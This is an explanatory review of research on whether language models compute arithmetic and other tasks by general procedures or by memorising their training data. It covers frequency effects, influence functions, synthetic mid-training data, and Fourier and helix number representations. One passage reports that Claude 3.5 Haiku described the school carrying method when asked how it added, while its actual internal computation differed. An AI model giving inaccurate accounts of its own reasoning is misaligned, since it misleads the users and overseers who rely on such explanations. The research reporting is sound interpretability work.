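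To find such pairs automatically, Chen and colleagues reasoned that practice on one phrase should improve prediction of the other. They treated each phrase as a context c and a final token x. Starting from a trained model with weights w, they took one training step of size η on the earlier phrase:

w′ = w + η ∇ log p(x₁ | c₁; w)

They then measured how much the step improved the model's prediction of the end of the later phrase:

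strength = log p(x₂ | c₂; w′) − log p(x₂ | c₂; w)

For unrelated phrases, the strength should be close to zero. To save computation, the researchers took each step on a batch of 128 earlier phrases. The resulting scores correlated at 0.71 with those from single phrases.

They then continued training GPT-2 models of four sizes on OpenWebText. In the pairs with the highest strength, they replaced the final token of the later phrase with a random one. As a control, they trained other copies on text with the same number of random tokens in random places. They tested the models on nine simple tasks, such as changing the tense of a verb or copying the input, with 64 to 128 solved examples in the prompt.

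Disrupting the parallel phrases reduced the margin of accuracy over chance by 51% on average, while random disruption reduced it by about 2%. For the largest model, with 1.6 billion weights, accuracy was 24.0 points above chance after the parallel phrases were disrupted and 41.2 points above chance after random disruption.

The models had become worse at using examples in a prompt, but they had not lost the ability to do the tasks themselves. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned them on 128 examples of each task, which changes the weights, the two versions of the largest model reached 62.4% and 62.1%. Exact repetition also didn't explain the result. When the researchers left repeated phrases intact and disrupted only the other pairs, few-shot accuracy still fell by 38%. Accuracy at copying fell by 82%, even though all the repeated phrases were still there to learn copying from.

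A weakness of the experiment is that ending a parallel phrase with a random token both removes an example and trains the model not to rely on patterns in the context. Chen and colleagues chose this method because GPT-2 had already learned from parallel phrases and they wanted to undo that learning. A model trained from scratch on text without such phrases might be less impaired. The largest model they tested was also very small by current standards.

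Whether a corpus contains examples of a task depends on how broadly the researcher defines an example. Few-shot prompting would have no examples if only complete prompts counted, but many accidental ones if parallel phrases counted too.

### Documents that influence an answer

When a corpus contains accidental examples, a model may have stored their answers or learned a procedure from them. The distinction is a matter of degree. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation in language models, defines memorisation roughly as learning with little generalisation and notes that there is no clear boundary between the two. In the extreme cases, a model that looks up an answer should depend on documents that contain that answer, whereas a model that follows a procedure should depend on documents that demonstrate the procedure. Those same demonstrations should help with many different problems.

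Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested this on two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. The ideal test would be to delete one document, retrain the model and see how much less likely its answer became. That would be far too expensive to repeat for millions of documents, so they estimated the effect with influence functions, which work as follows:

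1. Give document x a small extra weight ε in training. Training then looks for the model weights θ that minimise (1/N) Σ L(xᵢ, θ) + ε L(x, θ), where L is the prediction error on a document and N is the number of documents.
2. Calculate how the best weights change as ε rises from zero. The rate of change is −H⁻¹∇L(x, θ). The gradient ∇L is the direction in which the error on x rises fastest. The matrix H, called the Hessian, describes how sharply the error on the whole corpus curves as the weights change.
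3. Combine this with the effect of the weights on f, the log-probability of the model's answer:

influence(x) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

Suppose a model had a single weight, with ∇f = 2, ∇L = −3 and H = 6. The influence would be −2 × (−3) / 6 = 1, so counting the document more heavily in training would make the answer more likely. If H were 60, the influence would be only 0.1, because moving the weight would raise the loss on the rest of the corpus more steeply.

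Ruis and colleagues divided each score by the answer's information content, −log p, to compare long and short answers. They could only approximate H, which has an entry for every pair of weights. The approximation treats layers as independent and covers only the MLP weights. As a check, they ranked the fine-tuning data of a 7B model by influence, removed the most influential documents and retrained. Accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number of documents at random.

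The main experiment scored 5 million documents sampled from pretraining, about 2.5 billion tokens, for 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions per model. The mathematical questions covered two-step arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, slopes of lines, and linear equations. The models wrote out their steps and could solve at least 80% of problems of each kind.

Ruis and colleagues looked for the answer to each question in its 500 most influential documents. They found it for 55% of the factual questions with the 7B model and 30% with the 35B model. For the mathematical questions, they found it only twice with the 7B model and never with the 35B model. The influential documents for these questions often showed how to solve the problem. For all 20 slope questions, the 35B model's top 100 included documents that gave the formula or a program for calculating a slope.

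The scores also tended to agree across questions of the same mathematical kind, so a document that helped with one slope problem usually helped with others. Factual questions mostly showed no such agreement. Part of the agreement came from how the models laid out their steps, but there was mostly no agreement across control questions that looked similar and required no reasoning.

Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models relied on procedural knowledge rather than retrieval for these problems. They acknowledge that the models may instead have depended on rare documents that the sample missed, but consider this unlikely, partly because the sample contained many of the answers. A search of part of the sample found the result of at least one step for 13 of the 20 two-step sums in documents outside the top 500, but only three such results in total for slopes and linear equations. The absence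 of answers from the top 500 is therefore more informative for two-step sums than for the other problems.

A model could have stored a common product such as 3 × 7 = 21 even if every document containing it had a low influence score. The product presumably appears in so many documents that removing any one of them would hardly affect the model. The results are good evidence that the models didn't depend on a few documents containing the answer, but they don't rule out that the models looked up very common facts as steps in a longer procedure. The study also leaves out the influence of the fine-tuning data.

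### Counting related phrases in questions and answers

Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, looked for stored answers by comparing a model's probabilities with counts from its corpus. They tested the Pythia models on translation, trivia questions from TriviaQA, exam questions from MMLU, and primary-school math problems from GSM8K.

A count of whole questions would usually be zero, so they used pairs of n-grams, which are sequences of n words. For each task, they took a phrase from a question and a phrase from its correct answer, and kept the pair if another model rated them as similar in meaning. In translation, this might match "la maison" with "the house". They then estimated from the Pile how often the answer phrase accompanies the question phrase:

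P(answer phrase | question phrase) = documents with both phrases / occurrences of the question phrase

If "la maison" occurred 1,000 times and 200 documents contained both phrases, the estimate would be 0.2. The researchers compared these estimates with the probabilities Pythia assigned to the same answer phrases. They call the rank correlation between the two "distributional memorization". A high value means that Pythia tends to assign higher probabilities to answer phrases that appear more often with the question phrase in the corpus.

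The correlation was strongest for TriviaQA, where it exceeded 0.35 with three-word phrases and grew with model size. It was weaker for MMLU, where it shrank as the models grew. It was not statistically significant for translation or GSM8K. Wang and colleagues conclude that models rely on memorisation for factual questions and on generalisation for translation and reasoning.

The evidence that models memorise trivia is more convincing than the evidence that they generalise. Wang and colleagues define generalisation as the opposite of memorisation, so a low correlation counts as generalisation whatever its cause. A model that is bad at a task could also produce a low correlation, and Pythia solved fewer than 5% of the GSM8K problems. Searching by similarity of meaning could also miss memorised arithmetic, because "23 times 18" and "414" aren't similar in meaning the way "la maison" and "the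 house" are.

For all four tasks, the larger models did better on test items whose phrase pairs were more common in the Pile. Wang and colleagues point out that this is consistent with both explanations, because more relevant text could help a model store answers or learn a general skill. Their results for translation also fit those of Briakou and colleagues. Translated sentences in a corpus can teach a model to translate even if it doesn't reproduce the particular phrases it has read. Larger Pythia models produced more pairs of phrases that never occurred together in the Pile.

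Since correlations can't show what the models learned from, Wang and colleagues added a smaller test similar to influence functions. For each test item, they selected 50 documents and compared the training step each document would produce with the step that would improve the answer. Documents containing both phrases had more influence than documents containing only the answer phrase, and influence was greatest for TriviaQA in the largest model. But 50 documents are a tiny part of the Pile, so this result supports the main analysis but isn't a thorough test of it.

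### Mathematics added on purpose

Developers no longer rely only on the arithmetic that happens to appear in web text. After OLMo 2's main pretraining, Walsh and colleagues added a shorter phase called mid-training, in which the model still learns to predict the next token, but from a smaller, carefully chosen set of text. One stated aim was to improve the model's score on GSM8K, so they assembled 10.7 billion tokens of mathematics, most of it synthetic.

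Other language models wrote much of the material. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for methods that infer whether a text was in a model's training data, OpenAI's GPT-4o generated one collection of 230 million tokens and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct generated another of about 6.5 billion. Walsh and colleagues also included 11 million tokens of plain arithmetic, such as "77 * 14 = 1078". They report that this arithmetic greatly reduced errors in the model's written steps, but they don't give a separate figure for its effect.

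Scores on GSM8K rose during mid-training, from 24.1% to 67.5% for the 7B model and from 56.2% to 78.8% for the 32B model. Mid-training changed more than the amount of mathematics in the data, but smaller tests on 200 GSM8K problems help to isolate the effect of the mathematics. When Walsh and colleagues continued training with ordinary pretraining text, the score fell from 28.5% to 27.0%. When they used about 200 million tokens of mathematics mixed with web text, it reached 63.5%.

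The form of the data also affected the score, which counting problems in the corpus would not reveal. Training on one set of synthetic problems with solutions written as Python code lowered the score to 25.0%. After Qwen rewrote the same kind of material in ordinary language, the score rose to 65.5%.

The plain sums also make it harder to rule out that the model is recalling stored answers. There are only 8,100 ways to multiply one two-digit number by another. Even at 100 tokens per sum, 11 million tokens would hold 110,000 sums, enough to include every two-digit multiplication 13 times. Walsh and colleagues don't report which numbers they used, so the coverage could be very different. But a correct answer to 23 × 18 from OLMo 2 is weaker evidence of a general procedure than the same answer from a model trained only on web pages.

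Developers also try to teach models procedures without showing them the test problems. Walsh and colleagues made 7,924 new problems by replacing the numbers in GSM8K's training examples, hoping the model would learn the calculation each word problem requires. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) describes training models on abstract, structured data before ordinary language, code or mathematics.

Like its predecessor, OLMo 3 had a mid-training phase meant to improve code, mathematics and question answering. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that they deliberately included instructions and written-out reasoning in the phase's 100 billion tokens. They also warn that undisclosed mid-training data can contain test questions, which can make a later training method appear to work when it doesn't. They released the data from every stage of OLMo 3, so other researchers can check.

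EleutherAI deliberately included computer-generated mathematics problems in the Pile, so even earlier models trained on it, such as GPT-J and Pythia, did not learn arithmetic entirely from accidental examples. Mid-training is more deliberate, because developers choose the data to raise particular test scores and place it near the end of training.

Anyone who repeats Razeghi and colleagues' analysis on a recent model therefore has to count the mid-training data as well as the web text. A number such as 23 may be rarer than 24 on the web but just as common in generated sums. Equal accuracy on the two numbers could then mean that the model learned a procedure that works for any number, or only that its training data included as many sums with 23 as with 24.

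## What a frequency effect implies about the mechanism

GPT-J multiplied by 24 much more accurately than by 23, and GPT-4 decoded rot-3 but hardly ever rot-2. Results like these suggest a simple argument about what happens inside a model:

1. A model with a general procedure would be equally accurate on common and rare inputs.
2. The model is less accurate on rare inputs.
3. Therefore the model has no general procedure.

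The conclusion follows if both premises are true. The equal-accuracy premise comes from Razeghi and colleagues, who wrote that a model with proper arithmetic skills should answer correctly no matter how common the operands are.

Their conclusion is more cautious than step 3. They say their results raise the question of how far models are actually reasoning, and that nobody should claim a model reasons before showing that its accuracy is robust to pretraining frequency. This puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims a model has a general procedure, but it doesn't show that the model lacks one.

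McCoy and colleagues make the even weaker claim that some tasks are harder than others for language models, not that models are incapable of them. This is why they mostly used simple prompts. To show that GPT-4 can't decode rot-2, they would have to rule out every possible prompt, but to compare rot-2 with rot-13, they only need to use the same kind of prompt for both. They do describe the intuition behind the equal-accuracy premise, though. If a person decoded a rot-13 message, we might assume they knew the method and could decode any other shift equally well.

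Finding that a model is less accurate on rare inputs is useful here only if the rare and common inputs are equally difficult, which is hard to guarantee. Even if they are, the argument fails if the equal-accuracy premise is false.

### Why a general procedure can favour common inputs

An answer depends on more than the procedure that computes it. Suppose the 3 key on Marr's cash register has become stiff from lack of use, and one press in ten enters a 2 instead. Sums of numbers containing a 3 will be wrong more often than others, even though the adding mechanism works as well as before.

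The same can happen at several points in a language model. If a model has a general procedure, the chance that it answers correctly by using it is roughly

accuracy = s × r × qⁿ × c

where

- s is the chance that the model uses the procedure on this item;
- r is the chance that it represents the input accurately enough;
- q is the chance of getting each step right, and n is the number of steps;
- c is the chance that the result becomes the model's answer, instead of losing to a likelier piece of text.

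The formula treats these chances as independent and leaves out correct answers that the model reaches in other ways. The equal-accuracy premise holds if s, r, q, n and c are the same for common and rare inputs. A pocket calculator meets this condition because it almost never fails at any point, but a trained network might not meet it. If r were 0.98 for 24 and 0.75 for 23, and the model did everything else perfectly, its accuracy on the two numbers would differ by 23 percentage points even though it multiplied both in the same way.

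There is good reason to expect r to depend on frequency. McCoy and colleagues point out that a model has had less practice with rare strings, so it may capture information about them less reliably. For example, it has probably processed the encoded form of "time" more often than that of "emit".

A gap can also appear because the model has an extra way of answering common questions. Suppose its general procedure solves 70% of both common and rare problems, and it has also stored the answers to 90% of the common problems but none of the rare ones. If it answers correctly whenever either method gives the right answer, and the two fail independently, its accuracy is 1 − (0.3 × 0.1), or 97%, on common problems and 70% on rare ones. The 27-point gap comes entirely from the stored answers. The second route to a rot-13 solution that Prabhakar and colleagues proposed for GPT-4 would have this effect.

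### A grammar rule with frequency effects

*Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers* (Wei, Garrette and colleagues, 2021) tested the link between rules and frequency on something simpler than multiplication. An English verb has to agree with its subject, so "the section adds nothing" is correct and "the section add nothing" is not. The rule is the same for every noun and verb. The researchers trained BERT models from scratch on Wikipedia, so they could count and change how often each verb occurred. They then hid the verb in a sentence and checked whether the model scored the singular or the plural form higher.

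They compared three possible systems. An idealised rule-follower never makes a mistake. An item-specific learner relies only on which words have occurred together, so it has no evidence about new subject-verb pairs. A rule-follower with noisy observations applies the rule correctly but sometimes misclassifies a word as singular or plural.

Ordinary sentences often contain other clues to the right verb form, so the researchers also built millions of grammatical but meaningless sentences. On these, BERT made errors on 15.6% of the subject–verb pairs that had occurred together in training and 17.6% of those that had not. A table of memorised pairs would have a 50% error rate on new pairs, the same as guessing. BERT had evidently learned something that applied beyond particular word pairs.

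Yet BERT also showed a large frequency effect. "Combat" occurred 102 times as often as "combats" in the training text, partly because it is also a noun. BERT's error rate on the meaningless sentences was 62.5% when the wrong form of a verb was at least 16 times as common as the right one, and 2.2% when the right form was more common by at least that factor.

To find out what caused this, Wei and colleagues removed every sentence containing any of 60 chosen verbs from the training data, then put back a fixed number. For one set of models, the two forms of each verb appeared equally often in the training data, with counts ranging from 1 to 10,000. BERT made fewer errors on these verbs the more often they occurred.

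The researchers then trained probes, which are small classifiers that predict a property from a model's internal representations. One probe predicted whether a verb was singular or plural. It was less accurate on rare verbs, so BERT represented their grammatical number less clearly. Another predicted which form the subject required, and its accuracy did not depend on the verb's frequency. The combined error rate of the two probes was close to BERT's, as one would expect if BERT has the rule but often misclassifies rare verbs.

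In a different set of models, the researchers fixed the frequency of the correct form at 100 or 1,000 and varied only the frequency of the wrong form. BERT chose the wrong form more often as it became more common, but the verb probe did no worse, so poor representations can't explain these errors. BERT seems to have chosen the more common word even when its representations contained the information needed to choose the right one.

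Wei and colleagues leave open whether this preference overrode the rule or BERT had no rule for such cases. A probe also can't establish that a model uses the information it finds in a representation. And agreement is a single choice between two forms, whereas multiplication takes several steps. But the equal-accuracy premise is meant to hold for any model with a general procedure, so one clear exception would refute it. BERT is a good candidate because it was nearly as accurate on new pairs as on familiar ones, yet did much worse on rare verbs.

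### Five mechanisms and what they predict

At least five mechanisms could make a model less accurate on rare items. Two involve no general procedure:

- Lookup. The model's accuracy depends on how often each problem occurred together with its answer.
- Patchy heuristics. The model combines partial rules, such as one for the last digit of a product and one for its approximate size. It has more of these rules, or better ones, for common inputs.

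The other three include a general procedure that does not always lead to the right answer:

- Poor representations. The model uses the same procedure for every input but represents rare terms less accurately. It might represent 23 in a way that is hard to distinguish from 22 or 24.
- Unreliable selection. The model can carry out the procedure but doesn't always use it when the task is rare. For a rare task, it might carry out a similar but more common one.
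- Competition from likely text. The procedure favours the right answer, but a general preference for likely text favours another.

*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) reports that three factors explained up to 98% of the variation in the probabilities that language models gave to words: the word's frequency, how likely it was after the few words before it, and how similar its meaning was to the context. The study covered 1,314 checkpoints from models with three architectures trained on the same text, as well as other models. The result makes competition from likely text plausible. It doesn't rule out a procedure for arithmetic, because sums are too rare in ordinary text to affect the figure much.

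The table shows what each mechanism predicts if nothing else affects accuracy.

| Mechanism | Rare items | Unseen items | Typical errors | More steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup | Right only if stored, so accuracy varies from problem to problem | No better than guessing | Answers to other stored problems, or likely guesses | No direct effect, but the model has stored fewer long problems |
| Patchy heuristics | Less accurate where fewer rules apply | Right where the rules happen to be sufficient | Partly right, such as a correct last digit in a wrong product | Less accurate, because more parts of the answer need a rule |
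| General procedure with poor representations | Less accurate on every problem that contains the rare term | Accurate on new combinations of familiar terms, but not on unfamiliar terms | Right answers to a neighbouring problem, such as 24 × 18 | Less accurate if the procedure uses the rare term repeatedly |
| General procedure, unreliably selected | Less accurate on rare tasks, whichever inputs they contain | As accurate as on other inputs to the same task | Right answers to a more common task | The same proportion of answers lost at every length |
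| General procedure competing with likely text | Less accurate only if the right answer is unlikely text | As accurate as on familiar items with equally likely answers | Answers that are likelier as text than the right one | A stronger preference for likely text as uncertainty builds up |

The errors are often more informative than the score. When GPT-J answered 462 for 23 × 18, it can't have misread one number and then multiplied correctly. Misreading 23 would give a multiple of 18, and misreading 18 would give a multiple of 23, but 462 is neither.

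McCoy and colleagues report an error GPT-4 made on the rare formula (7/5)x + 31. For an input of 328, it answered 457.6, but the right answer is 490.2. The Celsius formula would have given 622.4, so GPT-4 doesn't seem to have simply used that formula instead, although it may have mixed up parts of the two.

Other errors fit more than one mechanism. Given the rot-12 version of "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning", GPT-4 returned "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet". A strong bias toward likely text could produce this sentence if the model had decoded only a little of the message, but so could a failure to start decoding at all. A single error can rule out a simple explanation of one answer, but researchers would need to classify many errors to learn which mechanism is typical.

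### How small losses add up

A small drop in accuracy on each step of a task can become a large drop on the whole answer, as with the scoring of whole sentences in the cipher tests. Suppose a model decodes each letter correctly 95% of the time in a common cipher and 85% of the time in a rare one. If the errors are independent, it decodes a seven-letter word correctly 70% of the time (0.95⁷) in the common cipher and 32% of the time (0.85⁷) in the rare one. The difference grows from 10 points per letter to 38 points per word.

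Longer answers amplify even smaller differences. The table compares accuracies of 99% and 95% per step:

| Steps | Whole answers right at 99% per step | Whole answers right at 95% per step | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 95% | 4 |
| 7 | 93% | 70% | 23 |
| 50 | 61% | 8% | 53 |
| 300 | 5% | below 0.1% | 5 |

With 50 steps, the model seems able to do the common task but not the rare one, although it gets 95% of the steps right in the rare task. With one step or 300, the same model shows almost no frequency effect. The size of a frequency effect therefore depends partly on how many steps the test items have.

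The same effect can occur in arithmetic. Multiplying two two-digit numbers by hand takes about eight steps: four single-digit products and some additions. With 99% accuracy per step, a model would get 92% of the answers right, and with 95% it would get 66%. This 26-point gap is larger than the one Razeghi and colleagues highlighted between 24 and 23. We can't tell from the accuracy figures whether GPT-J multiplied in steps like these, but a small difference in how it handled 24 and 23 could produce a gap of that size.

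Real errors are rarely independent. A model that misunderstands the rule will get most of the letters wrong together, so the whole-answer score exaggerates differences in accuracy much less. A model can also correct a wrong letter when it writes the final word, as GPT-4 often did. Scoring each letter or digit separately is one way to measure this amplification. GPT-4's unrelated answers in rot-8 and rot-10 show that amplification can't explain all the gaps between ciphers.

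Prabhakar and colleagues tested where the errors in individual steps arise by varying the temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks a token other than its most probable one. A model that followed the rule would give the right letter a probability of 100%, so temperature would make no difference. GPT-4 decoded rot-13 better at a low temperature, which means that some of its errors came from randomly picking less probable tokens. But it still made errors at a temperature of zero, where it always picks the most probable token, so some errors must arise earlier, in the computation that produces the probabilities.

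### Equal accuracy without a general procedure

Equal accuracy on common and rare inputs doesn't establish that a model has a general procedure, either. GPT-J converted decades to years perfectly, and it may have learned to add a zero, but the test contained at most 100 numbers, so it could have memorised the answers. A set of heuristics that together cover every problem in the test would also produce equal accuracy.

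Near-perfect scores can also hide a frequency effect. If a model gets 99.9% of the steps right with common numbers and 99.5% with rare ones, it will answer 99.3% and 96.6% of seven-step problems correctly. A test with a few dozen rare items would probably miss the difference. On 200-step problems, the same model would score 82% and 37%. Longer problems can therefore expose a small difference in per-step accuracy.

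Memorisation needs a different remedy, because longer problems differ from the stored ones in more than length. The most direct test is to withhold some problems from the training data. A model that has stored whole answers will fail on the withheld problems, even if they are short and contain common numbers.

Equal accuracy on rare and common items can also be a coincidence. If the rare items in a test happen to be easier, this may cancel out the effect of frequency.

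### Models that combine several strategies

The argument from frequency assumes that a model either has a general procedure or lacks it. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, studied a case where neither description fits well. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10 until it answered all 1,000 possible problems correctly.

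They then asked what the model had computed by each layer. One hypothesis was that it had added the first two numbers but not yet the third. To test this, they used a form of activation patching that replaces only part of a layer's activations. Suppose the model is adding 2 + 3 + 4, and they insert the part that supposedly represents the first sum, taken from a run on 5 + 1 + 7. If the hypothesis is right, the model should answer 6 + 4 = 10. The hypothesis's faithfulness is the proportion of such swaps that produce the predicted answer.

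In the first four layers, the network still represented the three numbers separately, and by layer 11 it had computed their sum. Between those layers, no hypothesis about a partial sum held for every input. The only hypothesis that did was that the network represented the complete answer in some form, but this is true of any network that adds correctly, so it doesn't explain how the network adds.

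Pîslar and colleagues therefore combined hypotheses, assigning different inputs to different ones. This exposed a trade-off between faithfulness and what they call strength, the proportion of inputs that a hypothesis with real internal structure covers. A researcher can get perfect faithfulness by claiming nothing about the intermediate steps, or full strength by applying one detailed hypothesis to every input even though it is sometimes wrong. In a second task, judging whether 64 logical expressions were true, single hypotheses were perfectly faithful for at most half the inputs, while one combination covered 75% and another 88%.

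The result means that a network can answer every input correctly and still process some inputs differently from others. It doesn't quite show that the network used different methods, because the hypotheses about addition describe stages of a calculation, and the network may have followed the same steps but completed them earlier for some inputs. The search also assigned each input to a hypothesis that already fitted it well, which gives a combination of hypotheses an advantage over any single one.

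Other researchers have found signs of a mixture by studying models' outputs. Prabhakar and colleagues described GPT-4's decoding as noisy reasoning influenced by memorisation and probability, because all three factors helped to predict its accuracy. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* used a similar method on questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. The researchers predicted a model's choices from three factors: which country appeared more often in its training text, which one the question named first, and how large the countries really are. They then removed each factor in turn and measured how much worse their predictions became.

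This method looks at the model's choices, not only at whether they are right. Larger countries tend to be mentioned more often (the correlation between log area and log number of mentions is 0.62), so a model that always picks the more familiar country will often be right without knowing anything about area. Questions like the one about France and Brazil distinguish this strategy from comparing areas, because Brazil is larger but the training text mentions France more often.

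In small models trained on enough examples of the task, the countries' true areas eventually became the best predictor of the models' choices. The models were still more accurate when the right answer was the more frequently mentioned country. Learning the task reduced the effect of frequency but did not eliminate it, so a frequency effect does not imply that a model relies only on frequency.

These statistical results do not show how many mechanisms a model contains, because a single mechanism can respond to several factors. Nor does a good fit with the true areas show that the model compares two areas, because a model that had memorised which country is larger in each pair would fit them just as well. Only pairs withheld from training can separate these possibilities, so the researchers withheld a fifth of the pairs in an additional experiment.

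If a model combines strategies, step 3 of the argument is too strong. A frequency effect could at most show that the model doesn't rely only on a flawless general procedure for every item. The model may still use such a procedure for many items, or for all of them alongside another strategy.

### What accuracy alone can exclude

If a model is reliably more accurate on some items than on equally difficult ones, it cannot always be using a general procedure that works perfectly. The gap in GPT-4's accuracy between rot-2 and rot-3 is strong evidence that it does not always use such a procedure.

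Accuracy can also rule out lookup as the only mechanism, if the model does much better than guessing on problems that its corpus did not contain. BERT does this on new subject–verb pairs. For arithmetic, researchers can avoid searching the corpus by using a test such as four-digit addition, which has far more possible problems than a corpus is likely to contain. A model might still look up single-digit sums and combine them, so lookup can be part of a general procedure.

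Matched tests can rule out a mechanism as the sole cause of a particular performance gap. McCoy and colleagues used the same answers in both acronym tests, so a preference for likely answers can't be the only cause of the gap between them. They also used the same inputs for both formulas, which rules out poor representations of those inputs as the only cause of that gap.

No pattern of accuracy can rule out patchy heuristics as a class, because someone can always propose a set of partial rules that covers exactly the items the model got right. The same is true of a general procedure with poor representations, since a researcher can always suppose that the model represents some terms badly enough to account for its mistakes.

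Interventions inside the model can distinguish between these two explanations. If GPT-J has a general procedure for multiplication but represents 23 poorly, correcting that representation should improve its answers to 23 × 18, 23 × 31 and every other product of 23. If it relies on separate heuristics for different products, the same correction should improve only some of those answers.

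## Mechanisms found inside models that do arithmetic

Researchers have intervened on several models, including GPT-J, during arithmetic, mostly addition. *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models* (Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan, 2023) traced the flow of information through GPT-J and other models, and later studies found much the same route. A few attention heads copy the operands and the operator to the final position, where MLPs in the middle and late layers produce the answer.

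Researchers disagree about whether those MLPs carry out a general procedure for adding or apply a large collection of partial rules. The two accounts imply different reasons why a model might do worse on rare numbers.

### How models represent numbers

If a model is less accurate on rare numbers because it represents them poorly, the problem should be visible in how it encodes them. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) examined the embeddings of the numbers 0 to 520 in GPT-2-XL, the largest version of GPT-2. They used Fourier analysis, which splits a sequence into waves that repeat at different intervals, or periods, and found strong waves at periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. A wave with period 2 separates even numbers from odd ones, and a wave with period 10 has the same value for all numbers with the same last digit.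 Other pretrained models had similar patterns.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found the same whole-number periods in GPT-J, along with a component that rises steadily with the size of the number. They modelled the residual stream for a number a as

h(a) = C × [a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

where C is a matrix fitted to the model's activations. With only one period, this describes a helix, because the numbers go round a circle while advancing along a line.

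To check that GPT-J uses this helix, they changed one operand in a sum, then replaced the model's activations for that operand with those the helix predicts for the original number. At the best layer, this raised the score of the original answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the original number's real activations and 3.09 for the predictions of a polynomial with as many terms.

The helix is a single formula for all numbers from 0 to 99, so 23 is unlikely to be badly encoded. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a helix with a period of 100 to every number that did not end in 3, and the omitted numbers, including 23, fell roughly where expected between their neighbours. This check is coarse. Neighbouring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on a circle of 100 numbers, so a small error could still make 23 hard to tell from 22. They did not compare how well the helix fits common and rare numbers.

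The number embeddings are learned from ordinary text, but they help a lot with addition. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2-XL on sums of two numbers up to 260, and it answered 99.74% of new sums correctly. The same network trained from random weights on the same task reached 94.44% and developed no short-period waves. A smaller GPT-2 trained from random weights reached only 53.95%, but with pretrained number embeddings, kept fixed during training, it reached 100% in all five runs.

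This last result is also evidence against embeddings causing a frequency effect. The small model could not have scored 100% if the embeddings of rarer numbers lacked the information needed to add them. But each number appeared in hundreds of its training sums, so its other layers could have adapted to any imprecise embeddings, while GPT-J had no such specialized training.

### Corpus frequency in the embeddings

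Strong waves alone do not show that a model has a usable representation of the last digit. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in plain counts of how often each number occurs in a corpus, with no model involved. These waves probably arise because people write round numbers more often than others.

Fu and colleagues then trained models with about 300 million weights on 10 billion tokens of web text and tested whether probes could recover the last digit from each embedding. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the transformer scored 85. An LSTM, an older type of network, scored no better than chance, although its period-10 wave was stronger than the transformer's.

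A simple case from their proof shows how this can happen. Let each embedding be a single number, e(n) = A × (last digit) + B × (number of tens). If A is 1 and B is 0.001, all the numbers ending in 3 have embeddings close to 3, so the last digit is easy to recover. If A and B are both 1, then 5, 14 and 23 all have the embedding 5, so the last digit can't be recovered. The period-10 wave is equally strong in both cases because its strength depends only on A.

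Fu and colleagues also replaced every number in the training text with a random one, keeping each number as common as before. The surrounding words and numbers then gave no information about it. The transformer's embeddings still had the same waves, but the probes could no longer recover the last digit. The representation also weakened when they moved short runs of numbers intact into unrelated text, and when they limited each training sequence to one or two numbers.

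A model therefore learns useful properties of a number such as 23 from the words and other numbers that occur with it, not from exposure to the number alone. This may help explain why GPT-J could multiply 23 badly even after processing it millions of times, although the experiment tested representations, not arithmetic.

### Rough size and exact last digit

Zhou and colleagues removed some of these waves from the outputs of the fine-tuned GPT-2-XL's components to find out how the model uses them to add numbers. Long-period waves distinguish numbers by their approximate size, and short-period waves by their remainders, such as the last digit.

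| Waves removed | From attention (%) | From MLPs (%) | From both (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| Long-period | 99.1 | 35.9 | 5.9 |
| Short-period | 78.4 | 98.1 | 27.1 |

Without the MLPs' long-period waves, the model's answers tended to be off by 10, 50 or 100 but have the right last digit. Without the short-period waves from attention, its answers were off by less than 6. The MLPs mostly estimated the size of the answer, while attention mostly determined its remainder.

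Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar division in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025). When the model added 36 and 59, one path estimated the sum and another determined its last digit. The second path included a feature that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, and promotes answers ending in 5. Combining the estimate with the last digit gave 95. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described the usual school method of carrying a 1.

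The estimate doesn't have to be very accurate. If the correct answer is 95, an estimate of 92 is close enough, because 95 is the nearest number ending in 5. An estimate of 89 would give 85 instead, which is wrong by exactly 10. Zhou and colleagues found that 93% of GPT-J's errors in addition were multiples of 10 when the prompt contained four solved examples.

The last-digit path uses a kind of lookup, but the frequency of an individual number should have little effect on it. There are only 100 ordered pairs of last digits, and 23 uses the same entries as 3, 13 and every other number ending in 3. The path that estimates size could still be less precise for rare numbers. If so, a model's errors on those numbers should more often be multiples of 10.

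Lindsey and colleagues also found that the feature for 6 and 9 was active in text without an explicit sum. One example was a journal citation in which the year of publication could be calculated from the journal's starting year and volume number. If such text helped to train the feature, the number of written sums in a corpus underestimates how often addition was useful for predicting the text during training.

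### Adding by rotation

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J adds by combining positions on circles, a method known as the Clock algorithm. Other researchers first found it in small networks trained on addition that wraps around at a fixed number, as hours do on a clock.

In the sum 23 + 18, for example, 23 is at 82.8 degrees and 18 is at 64.8 degrees on the circle with period 100, where each unit is 3.6 degrees. The angles add up to 147.6 degrees, which is the position of 41. On the circle with period 10, each unit is 36 degrees, so the last digits, 3 and 8, are at 108 and 288 degrees. These add up to 396 degrees, which is one full turn plus 36 degrees, so the last digit of the answer is 1.

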